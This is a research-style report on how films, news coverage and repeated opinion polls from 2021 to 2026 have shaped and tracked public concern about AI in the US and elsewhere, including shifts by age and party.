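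If the image of the robot had been the main source of the fear, the fear should have declined along with it. The fear may have had other causes by 2023, or the films may have created a fear that no longer depended on the image. The surveys can't show whether either explanation is right, because each one sampled different people. "Robot" is also an odd answer to a question about feelings, so its ranking only roughly measures how readily people think of robots.

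Americans became slightly more likely to compare AI to a robot as chatbots spread. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 12 months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most of the 11,790 valid responses into 20 groups. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10 percent each, followed by search engines at 9 percent. Robots accounted for 8 percent, about the same as assistants. Some people in the robot group mentioned the Terminator, but others described something milder, such as a robot that "tries to think" but has no feelings.

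Metaphors comparing AI to robots, assistants, teachers and friends became more common over the period, while those comparing it to computers and search engines became less common. The correlation between the robot group's frequency and time was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise, so it measures how consistent the trend was rather than how large. The share of humanlike metaphors grew by 34 percent. Americans seem to have moved from thinking of AI as a machine to thinking of it as a kind of person, usually a pleasant one.

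The evidence for "pleasant" is weaker than the rest. Cheng and colleagues used software to score each metaphor's warmth by comparing it with lists of warm and cold words. The average score was warm for 19 of the 20 groups, all except "thief". But the method also gave positive warmth scores to "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief", neither of which is a compliment. A metaphor such as "god" could also express either admiration or dread.

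The image of the rebellious machine has evidently not stopped Americans from noticing other dangers of AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected the fears of 330 people representative of the US population. Fewer job opportunities came up 144 times, irresponsible use of AI 66 times, misinformation 55 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times and AI gaining consciousness 19 times. The last two themes, the closest to a film plot, made up about one in seven of the fears in the published list. Some of the people who mentioned loss of control may have been thinking of researchers' warnings instead of films.

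### Film robots after ChatGPT

The closest study of how people use film images comes from Hungary, where Hollywood supplies most of the science fiction. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 30 university students in 2021–22 and another 30 in 2024–25, none of whom studied science or technology. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future and, separately, to say what they expected to happen.

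Students brought up science fiction unprompted in 50 of the 60 interviews, although 45 of the students said they didn't like the genre. Some had picked up its plots from jokes and conversations. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of the eight had brought it up themselves. People who don't cite films as a reason for their fears may still be drawing on them, which weakens one of Young and Carpenter's arguments. However, the interviewers asked about robots as well as AI and invited students to describe a catastrophe, which made film references more likely.

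The students described disasters easily, sometimes just by naming a film. The good futures they described were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes. But most didn't expect the disasters to happen as films show them. They typically thought films exaggerate a real problem. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and only six dismissed it entirely. A few had even become more positive about AI because they found the films relentlessly negative.

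In the 2021–22 interviews, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. By the 2024–25 interviews, many had used ChatGPT or similar tools. Students relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought that using the tools had shown them how much the films exaggerated, while others wondered what might follow if a chatbot could already talk so fluently. Students now mostly pictured AI as a chatbot rather than a film robot, but their idea of how it could end in catastrophe still came from films. Each round included only 30 students, and different students each time, so this account of the change is plausible rather than measured.

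The lasting image of AI from films may even make people less worried about extreme risks. The students tended to place film-like disasters 100 to 200 years in the future. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like science fiction. A reader of Carpenter's post about the 2013 survey similarly worried that the phrase "killer robots" would make a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test that possibility as well, and that the phrase had little effect in either direction.

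## Has news coverage kept to its first accounts of AI danger?

Content analyses of newspaper archives do not show journalists keeping to one early account of AI's dangers. For decades they wrote more about AI's promise than its dangers. The mix of dangers they covered changed as new ones emerged, though the old ones rarely disappeared.

### How researchers count frames

In the traditional method, people read each article and record what it contains, using written definitions. Several of them code some of the same articles to check that they agree. Software can cover far more text. A keyword search finds articles that contain chosen words, a topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and a language model can read an article and pick a category for it. Any of these methods can find a frame that isn't there or miss one that is, so researchers compare the software's labels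 with human ones. Precision is the share of its labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A topic model can also miss a frame entirely. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 through 2025 that contained both an AI term and a word such as "risk" or "threat". A topic model found 18 topics, and Shen used software to match the 14 most relevant to seven categories of harm. The categories for unsafe or failing AI systems and for discrimination both received a weight of zero, yet the collection included an article headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". The "misinformation" category peaked mainly when the newspaper covered AI policy,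 such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act. A reader who saw only the category names would therefore conclude that the *Journal* had ignored extinction and focused on misinformation.

### Three decades of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016) provide the longest detailed data series on news coverage in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched everything the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million articles, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three online workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI's future and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

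Coverage shrank after 1987, when the AI industry had failed to live up to its promises, reached its lowest point in 1995 and began growing rapidly in late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. That balance hardly changed, but specific worries became more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and ethical worries grew too. Fear for jobs rose sharply in the last years of the series, while the hope that AI would make work easier became less common.

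Some of these trends started from a low base. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years of articles. The coding rule was also lenient, since Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three workers marked it. When they tested the rule on military uses of AI, its precision was 0.81, so about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes would have removed the false labels but missed 41 percent of the true cases, lowering the F1 score from 0.90 to 0.74. Both F1 scores are slightly too high, because the test left out cases that all three workers had overlooked. A lenient rule should inflate how common a concern appears more than it distorts the trend, provided the workers made mistakes at the same rate in old and new articles.

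The list of concerns is a bigger problem. It illustrated loss of control with two film scenarios, Skynet and *Ex Machina*, so a scientist's warning and a joke about *The Terminator* would both count as loss of control. It had no entry for discrimination, so the study could not have detected the bias frame. The series is therefore little help in determining whether researchers' warnings were replacing film plots, or when journalists began to write about unfair algorithms.

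For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts. Of these, 40 mentioned AI and 247 mentioned robots. The robots were mostly missiles in the 1950s and mostly in space in the 1960s and 1970s. The first article expressing concern that AI would take jobs appeared in the early 1980s, about three decades before Frey and Osborne published their estimate. The first report of a robot killing a factory worker also dates from the early 1980s. Readers of the *Times* could have learned of both of these ordinary dangers around the time *The Terminator* reached cinemas.

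### More business than danger

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, sampled 399 articles published in five large US newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, and had three graduate students code them. Business was the most common main topic, at 35 percent of articles. About 53 percent of the articles mentioned a benefit of AI and 48 percent a risk, most often the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs or lost privacy. Journalists described these risks fairly concretely but were vaguer about threats to human existence.

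The mix could change fast. Ethics came up in 8 percent of the 2017 articles (about 10) and 27 percent of the 2018 ones (38). The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Most of the articles that raised ethical questions did so briefly, often in the introduction or the last paragraph.

Chuan and colleagues found that science fiction was the main topic of only 15 of the 399 articles. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis on three newspapers and a cable news network, found that "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science" was one of the two most common frames, although most of the stories were positive. Both findings can be true because the first study counted articles about science fiction, while the thesis examined how stories were framed, and a journalist can describe a creation escaping its creators without mentioning a film.

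British coverage in the same period was even more commercial. Brennen, Nielsen and colleagues analyzed eight months of reporting in six mainstream UK outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nearly 60 percent of articles dealt with new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government sources. Elon Musk, who had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, appeared in 12 percent of articles. Left-leaning outlets paid more attention to discrimination and privacy, and right-leaning ones to economics and geopolitics.

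The German results are similar. In *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) ran a topic model on 4,968 articles that had AI in the title or introduction and appeared in Germany's most widely read outlets from 2018 through 2021. They sorted the resulting 25 topics into six broad perspectives. The economic perspective was the largest, and coverage of ethics and society stayed low throughout. Fiction about AI was a separate topic within arts coverage, which expanded when an important book or film came out.

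A topic model, however, analyzes only an article's words, not its pictures. *Robots and Code* observes that German journalists still depict AI's potential dangers with robots, androids and other science fiction images. Young and Carpenter noticed the same habit in articles about autonomous weapons. A reader could finish a sober article about regulation and remember the robot pictured at the top.

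Other new technologies have also received optimistic early coverage. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), which reviews research on news about emerging technologies, reports that journalists tend to stress benefits over risks, though the balance has shifted over time for some technologies, such as nanotechnology. If AI had a first frame in the news, it was probably that of a promising product.

### Before and after ChatGPT

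The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 changed the amount and tone of news coverage. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before the release with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, with publishers in the US, the UK and India. Software then labeled every sentence about AI with "semantic frames", the situations that words bring to mind. The word "warn", for example, implies a person who warns and something to fear. The researchers selected the frames that concern danger, and two people coded 400 of the sentences that contained them.

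| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all semantic frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source of danger (each coder) | 35%, 31% | 64%, 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI (each coder) | 13%, 16% | 28%, 30.5% |

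Danger became only somewhat more common as a theme, but AI's role in it changed a great deal. Before the release, most sentences about danger were neutral about AI or presented it as protection against some other harm. Afterwards, about two-thirds presented AI as the threat. Some of the increase came from specific new worries, such as email fraud and cheating in schools. Unexplained references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" roughly doubled.

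The growth in volume matters more than any of these percentages for what readers saw. Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives about 50 articles a month with danger language before the release and about 380 after it. Readers in 2023 therefore had far more chances to absorb a frightening account of AI than readers a year earlier. That repetition may have helped the account persist, as repetition did for frames in the health care experiment by Druckman and colleagues.

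The two halves of the comparison contain different mixes of publishers, which weakens it. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles date from before the release, and the Indian sites had published very little on AI by then. If these newcomers wrote more about danger than sites such as Forbes, which had covered AI all along, the average would rise even if no publisher changed its tone. Articles also mentioned AI more often after the release (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), so each had more chances to include a danger frame. That could explain some of the rise in the table's second row, but not the rise in the third.

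Other researchers have found a similar change using different methods. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo that applied an "AI anxiety index" to newspaper headlines and found more coverage and more negative feeling after the release. It also cites an analysis of the technology magazine *WIRED* in which both positive and negative sentiment became stronger over time.

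Coverage has kept growing. Shen's collection made up 0.31 percent of everything the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025, with especially fast growth after 2022. But the collection would include an article about a new chatbot if it also mentioned a banking crisis. In four of Shen's 18 topics, at most 3 of each topic's 20 most typical articles dealt with harm from AI. Part of the increase therefore reflects AI's spread into ordinary business news.

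### Which harms come first

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured which harms journalists write about most in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm, summarize the harms and sort them into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

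| Harm | Share of articles reporting any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% |
| – of which economic, including lost jobs | 25.3% |
| – of which deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| – of which privacy | 13.6% |
| – of which discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
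| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk accounted for about 1,180 of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers collected, or less than 3 percent. Economic harm came up more than three times as often, and discrimination nearly twice as often. The order was much the same in every region.

GPT-4o's labels were not very accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.60 across all the categories the researchers tried. The researchers reported only the categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the true cases, but in some of these more than a third of its labels were wrong. In many of the errors, the model chose another plausible category. The ranking is probably right where the gaps are wide, such as between economic and existential harm, but the gap between content safety and existential harm is too small to trust.

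Coverage from the same years looks different when sorted into other categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries and uses the seven categories that Shen later adopted. GPT-4o did much better with these categories (F1 of 0.90). Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 37 percent of the US articles, malicious use in 31 percent, and discrimination and toxic content in 20 percent. AI safety and system failures also reached 20 percent, but this figure can't be compared directly with the 7 percent for catastrophe because the category includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as machines that wipe out humanity. Within it, left-wing US outlets mostly wrote about the chatbots, and right-wing outlets mostly wrote about the threat to humanity.

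The same label covered different stories in other categories too, so a frame can persist in the news even as its content changes. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36 percent of articles from right-wing US outlets and 25 percent of those from left-wing ones, whereas in Britain in 2018 it was left-leaning outlets that stressed discrimination. The American right-wing articles often complained of bias against conservatives, while the left-wing ones described harm to people of color, such as a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error.

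Both studies pool nearly three years of articles, so they can't show whether the order changed after ChatGPT. There is less information about coverage since then. Experts interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025* (2025) disagreed about what the coverage lacked. One said most stories were about products and capabilities, much as they had been in Britain in 2018. Victoria Nash, director of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the press covered the risks well, especially risks to children, but neglected the benefits.

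### Do old dangers leave the news?

The fear of job loss has lasted longest in the news. It appeared in the *New York Times* by the early 1980s, grew sharply in the 2010s, ranked among the most common risks in American newspapers by 2018 and belonged to the largest group of harms in worldwide coverage after 2022. No single study used the same definition for all four decades, so these results cannot show whether its share of coverage rose or fell over that time. They do show that the news continued to cover job loss after it began covering bias, fraud and extinction.

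Some ideas have faded. "Space weapons" was a typical keyword for *Times* articles on AI only in the late 1980s. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then became less common. When they reappeared, journalists were often recalling that earlier disappointment.

Events explain much of the rise and fall in AI coverage. In Germany, coverage rose when the government published its AI strategy in late 2018, fell back to its early-2018 level when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and recovered in 2021 around the time of the proposed AI Act. The swings were largest in regional newspapers, which at the start of the pandemic published only a fifth to a third as many AI articles as at their peak. People who read only a regional paper would have seen AI coverage come and go, which is closer to the conditions in which framing effects fade than to constant repetition.

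An event can also bring back an old fear, now voiced by people with more authority than filmmakers. In 2009 the *Times* reported on computer scientists who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. In 2015 it linked similar worries to Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, words related to warning appeared at three times their earlier rate, and statements by experts and leaders became more common.

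A small number of people may shape news coverage of AI. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on 30 years of coverage in the US and the UK, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space. In another study they cite, one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles. Such a group could keep the same frames in circulation for years, but coverage could also change quickly if a few of them changed their minds.

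### Does coverage change what people believe?

Chuan and colleagues say they do not assume that coverage causes opinion. They also cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about machines doing many human jobs. American newspapers then covered AI mainly as a business story and mentioned benefits slightly more often than risks, so the public had not simply adopted their tone. But the survey asked about jobs, one of the risks that newspapers mentioned most.

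To check whether their results held outside the newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained software to recognize fear of losing control in *Times* paragraphs, then ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. The fear became more common there too, in a similar pattern. Reddit users may have picked it up from the news, or they may have been reacting to the same events as the journalists. Fast and Horvitz did not test whether the rise came first in the newspaper or on Reddit, and Reddit users are not typical of the public.

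There is better evidence for agenda-setting, a more modest effect in which coverage influences which subjects people consider important. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden, describes research by Shehata and Strömbäck on the causal effect of traditional news, which found that issues with more coverage tended to become more important to the public over time. If the same holds for AI, the surge in coverage after ChatGPT should have made people think about AI more often, but it would not have determined whether they worried about their jobs or their survival.

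Experiments show that framing can also shift opinion about AI in a particular direction. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a 2021 survey experiment by Bingaman and others found that presenting AI as technological progress made people more supportive of related policies, while presenting it as a risk made them less supportive. In a follow-up survey, trust in the media and conversations with other people also made a difference. The review also claims that changes in the tone of coverage influence public feeling over time, but some of the research it cites, such as a sentiment analysis of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers, measures only the articles, not public feeling.

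Timing alone can't show whether news coverage changes opinion either. In the UK government's surveys, the lead of "scary" over other one-word reactions to AI grew between 2022 and 2023, as danger became more prominent in the news. In those months, millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time, and experts began to issue public warnings. Only a panel that also recorded what people read could separate these influences. A German project, MeMo:KI, tracks public opinion alongside the news. Its *Media analysis* has covered articles about AI in the 34 German outlets with the widest reach every month since 2021, which should at least make it possible to see whether coverage changes before or after opinion does.

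## What do repeated polls show about public concern since 2021?

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Concern rose sharply once, between December 2022 and August 2023, and the national total has changed little since. McClain and Park (2026) report the full series in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

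| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

### One jump and a plateau

The December 2022 survey began 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the jump came in the months when millions of people first tried a chatbot and news sites wrote far more about AI's dangers. The "equally" group shrank by 10 points and the "more excited" group by 5, so at least one in seven Americans must have changed their answer in less than eight months.

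By 2022 Americans had seen decades of robot films and read about job losses for nearly ten years, yet most were not mainly concerned about AI. This counts against the idea that early descriptions of AI had already settled public opinion.

The plateau is harder to interpret. The last four results are consistent with no change, because the margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points and two surveys of that size could easily differ by up to about 2.5 points by chance. In the longest follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14 percent of the effect of AI conversations remained after a median of ten months. If the 14-point rise in concern had faded as much, only about 2 points of it would have remained, and Pew would have found about 40 percent of Americans mainly concerned in August 2024, not 51 percent. Either something kept renewing the concern, such as steady news coverage, or people had learned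 something that permanently changed their view.

Pew's question also doesn't cover what people are concerned about. McClain and Park note that job loss was already among the top reasons for concern in 2021. Someone who worried about jobs in 2023 and about fake videos in 2026 would have given the same answer both times, even though one frame had replaced another.

### Could the wording explain the jump?

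Pew changed the question after the first survey. The November 2021 version asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures (Pew Research Center, 2026). Later versions say only "artificial intelligence (AI)". The harmless examples might have made AI sound less threatening, so dropping the definition could have raised concern.

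Dropping the definition can't explain the jump, because Pew had already done so by December 2022, when concern was 38 percent, and the wording stayed the same as concern rose to 52 percent. The new wording could only have affected the comparison between 2021 and 2022, when concern rose by one point and the "more excited" group shrank by three. In those 13 months, a real change in opinion might have hidden an effect of the wording, or the wording might have hidden a real change, so December 2022 is a safer starting point than 2021 for measuring how far concern has risen.

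Pew has changed how it collects answers too. Everyone answered online until June 2024, and some people have answered by telephone since then. This change came after the jump in concern, and concern was nearly the same in the last online-only survey in the series (52 percent) and the next one (51 percent). Pew also reverses the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" for some respondents, so neither answer benefits from always coming first.

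### Young adults and people in their fifties moved in opposite directions

The national total has been flat since 2023, but concern has changed substantially within age groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that was more concerned than excited.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
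| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. From 2023 to 2026, it rose by another 13 points among adults under 30 but fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The older group went from being 17 points more concerned than the younger group in 2023 to 8 points less concerned in 2026.

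Results for age groups are less precise than the total. A group that made up a quarter of the 2026 sample would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, twice that of the whole sample, so changes of two or three points could easily be sampling error. The two large changes are much larger than that. The decline among people aged 50 to 64 was also steady, at three to five points in each survey.

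Concern may have risen among young adults partly because they fear for jobs and partly because of their own experience with AI. Most say they use chatbots, but McClain and Park report that they are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as help it. The reason concern fell among people aged 50 to 64 is less clear. They may have grown used to AI after the alarm of 2023, but people over 65 lived through the same alarm and are nearly as concerned as they were then.

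These shifts are hard to reconcile with the idea that first impressions last. Adults under 30 were the least concerned age group in 2021 and have since become more concerned than every group except people over 65. If their first impression of AI was hopeful, it did not keep them from becoming worried later.

### The parties traded places

The gap in concern between the political parties closed and then reversed. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI. By June 2025 the two parties were level, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). A year later, 56 percent of Democrats were mainly concerned, compared with 49 percent of Republicans. The figures count independents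 who lean toward a party as members of it.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | About 46% | Republicans higher by about 15 points |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans higher by 13 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Level |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats higher by 7 |

From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans, leaving the national total unchanged.

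One explanation is that voters took cues from political leaders. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 with a policy of promoting AI, and Republicans may have followed the new administration while Democrats reacted against it. The Washington Times (2026) points to the same sequence in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks companies' reputations. Republicans and Democrats held similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 hardly any Democrats viewed them favorably. In between, the administration pushed for deregulation and new infrastructure and reversed earlier federal oversight. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the poll can't show that these cues changed voters' minds. The two readings from 2023 and 2025 also can't show whether Republican concern fell before or after the change of president.

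A single party cue loses half its effect within days, so cues could explain a change that lasted for years only if voters kept receiving them. This is plausible when the president often talks about AI.

Another possibility is that people worry less about a powerful technology when their own party oversees it. A Democrat could think AI is as dangerous as before but feel more concerned because a Republican government now regulates it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives some support to this idea by reporting the percentages of Americans with little or no confidence in the government and in companies.

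| Little or no confidence in … | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Doubts about the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans, as one would expect after a change of president. The two parties also diverged in their doubts about companies, though by less, and again the national total did not change. The 2024 election did not change who runs the companies, so distrust of the government alone can't account for that result. Democrats may now see the companies as allies of the administration, or they may have become warier of AI itself.

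If people trust their own party's government, Republicans should have been more concerned than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, and they were. Elite cues explain the 2021 gap less well, because AI was not yet a prominent political issue and party leaders said little about it. The gap may also have been unrelated to who was in office. Neither explanation accounts for the jump in 2023, because concern rose in both parties, by 15 points among Democrats and about 13 among Republicans between 2021 and 2023.

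Age can't explain much of the change in the gap between the parties either. Suppose adults under 30 made up 25 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans, and people aged 50 to 64 made up 22 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans. The opposite changes in these two groups' concern after 2023 would then have shifted the gap by about 2 points, but it shifted by 20.

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a March telephone survey, found that 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89 and 78 percent and narrows the gap to 11 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) likewise reports that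 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" that September. The parties differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry, and Pew's question misses much of this difference because it measures only whether concern outweighs excitement.

### What other questions find

Other repeated polls do not all show a plateau. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44 percent said more harm and 38 percent said more good. By March 2026 the split had widened to 55 to 34, and it was nearly the same, 53 to 34, in the September edition of *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

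Over roughly the same year, Pew's measure of concern rose by only two points, while the share answering "more harm" in Quinnipiac's poll rose by 11. Part of the difference comes from people who had not made up their minds. The share who gave Quinnipiac no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, which accounts for 7 of the 11 points. The other 4 came from "more good". Pew offers no "don't know" option, so people without a firm view may choose "equally concerned and excited" instead.

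YouGov (2025) found an earlier rise in the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. Pew's total fell by a point between August 2024 and June 2025. YouGov surveys an opt-in panel that anyone can join, so changes in who signs up could produce a false trend. But Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers and also found a rise, which suggests that opt-in sampling doesn't fully explain YouGov's result. Predictions of harm may have kept growing after feelings of concern had leveled off. Pew's question also misses any change from slight to extreme concern, because the person's answer stays the same.

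YouGov also asked about particular harms. From March to June 2025, the percentage of Americans who were "very concerned" rose from 45 to 50 for dependence on technology, from 44 to 49 for loss of human creativity, from 58 to 63 for misleading deepfakes and from 41 to 46 for less face-to-face contact. Because all four rose equally, the change looks more like a general rise in concern, or a June sample that happened to contain more worried people, than a reaction to news about one harm, such as deepfakes. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance could explain the increases. The four results do not confirm one another, because the same people answered all four questions in each poll.

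*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026, Our World in Data) compares differently worded questions from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center. All five polls found more negative views than positive ones. Strong feelings were also mostly negative. In the Ipsos poll, 17 percent said AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent said it was "extremely good". Gallup, which, like Pew, offers a middle answer, found only 9 percent with a positive view.

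Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random. To show how opt-in polls can mislead, the article cites one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed. That case is extreme, and opt-in pollsters such as YouGov select and weight their respondents to match the population, but opt-in results are still weaker evidence of how common an opinion is.

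The direction is consistent, but the numbers depend heavily on which answers a poll offers. The clearest example is a February 2026 survey in which Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have on society and on them personally. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) gives the results.

| Question | Date | Negative | Positive | Other answers |
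|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned or excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 38% |
| Effect on society (Pew Research Center) | February 2026 | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Effect on one's own life (Pew Research Center) | February 2026 | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| More harm or good in one's day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |

The last two questions cover nearly the same subject and were asked only a month apart, but the negative share differs by 24 points. Almost half of Pew's respondents gave an answer other than "positive" or "negative", while Quinnipiac offered only two choices and nearly everyone picked one. A trend is therefore meaningful only within a single poll series.

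Quinnipiac's separate questions about concern and excitement show why a middle answer is so popular. In March 2026, 80 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 35 percent were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15 percent were both. A message about AI's dangers could make these people more concerned without making them less excited.

More people express unease when asked about the speed of AI development than when Pew asks how they feel about AI. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents to an Associated Press-NORC Center poll said AI was developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting US workers and keeping AI under human control. Some of the 64 percent presumably like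 AI but want it to develop more slowly.

### More use has not brought reassurance

Personal experience with AI has not so far reduced concern in the country as a whole, though it might be expected to if concern came mainly from films and headlines. According to Good Faith Media, the share of adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, while Pew's measure of concern stayed level. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who told Quinnipiac they had used AI to research a topic grew from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who expected more harm than good grew almost as much.

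Even so, regular users are more positive than other people. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51 percent of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27 percent expected a negative one. Enthusiasts probably started using AI first, which would explain how use and pessimism could grow together. Someone who starts using a chatbot in 2026 because an employer requires it may like it less than someone who tried one out of curiosity in 2022.

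In a Quinnipiac poll, 50 percent of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also far more likely to be at least somewhat excited (44 percent against 12), so people who feel well informed seem to have stronger feelings of both kinds. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and those who were already worried may have read more about AI as a result.

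### Concern outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025 and found that in the median country 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that concern was highest in the United States and Italy. It was lowest in India, at 19 percent, and South Korea, at 16 percent.

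South Koreans and Italians can watch the same Hollywood films, so those films alone can't explain why people in one country are much more worried than people in the other. Local films, economic hopes, trust in government and differences in how people answer surveys may also play a part. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect from films, but any impression of AI they leave is compatible with very different levels of concern.

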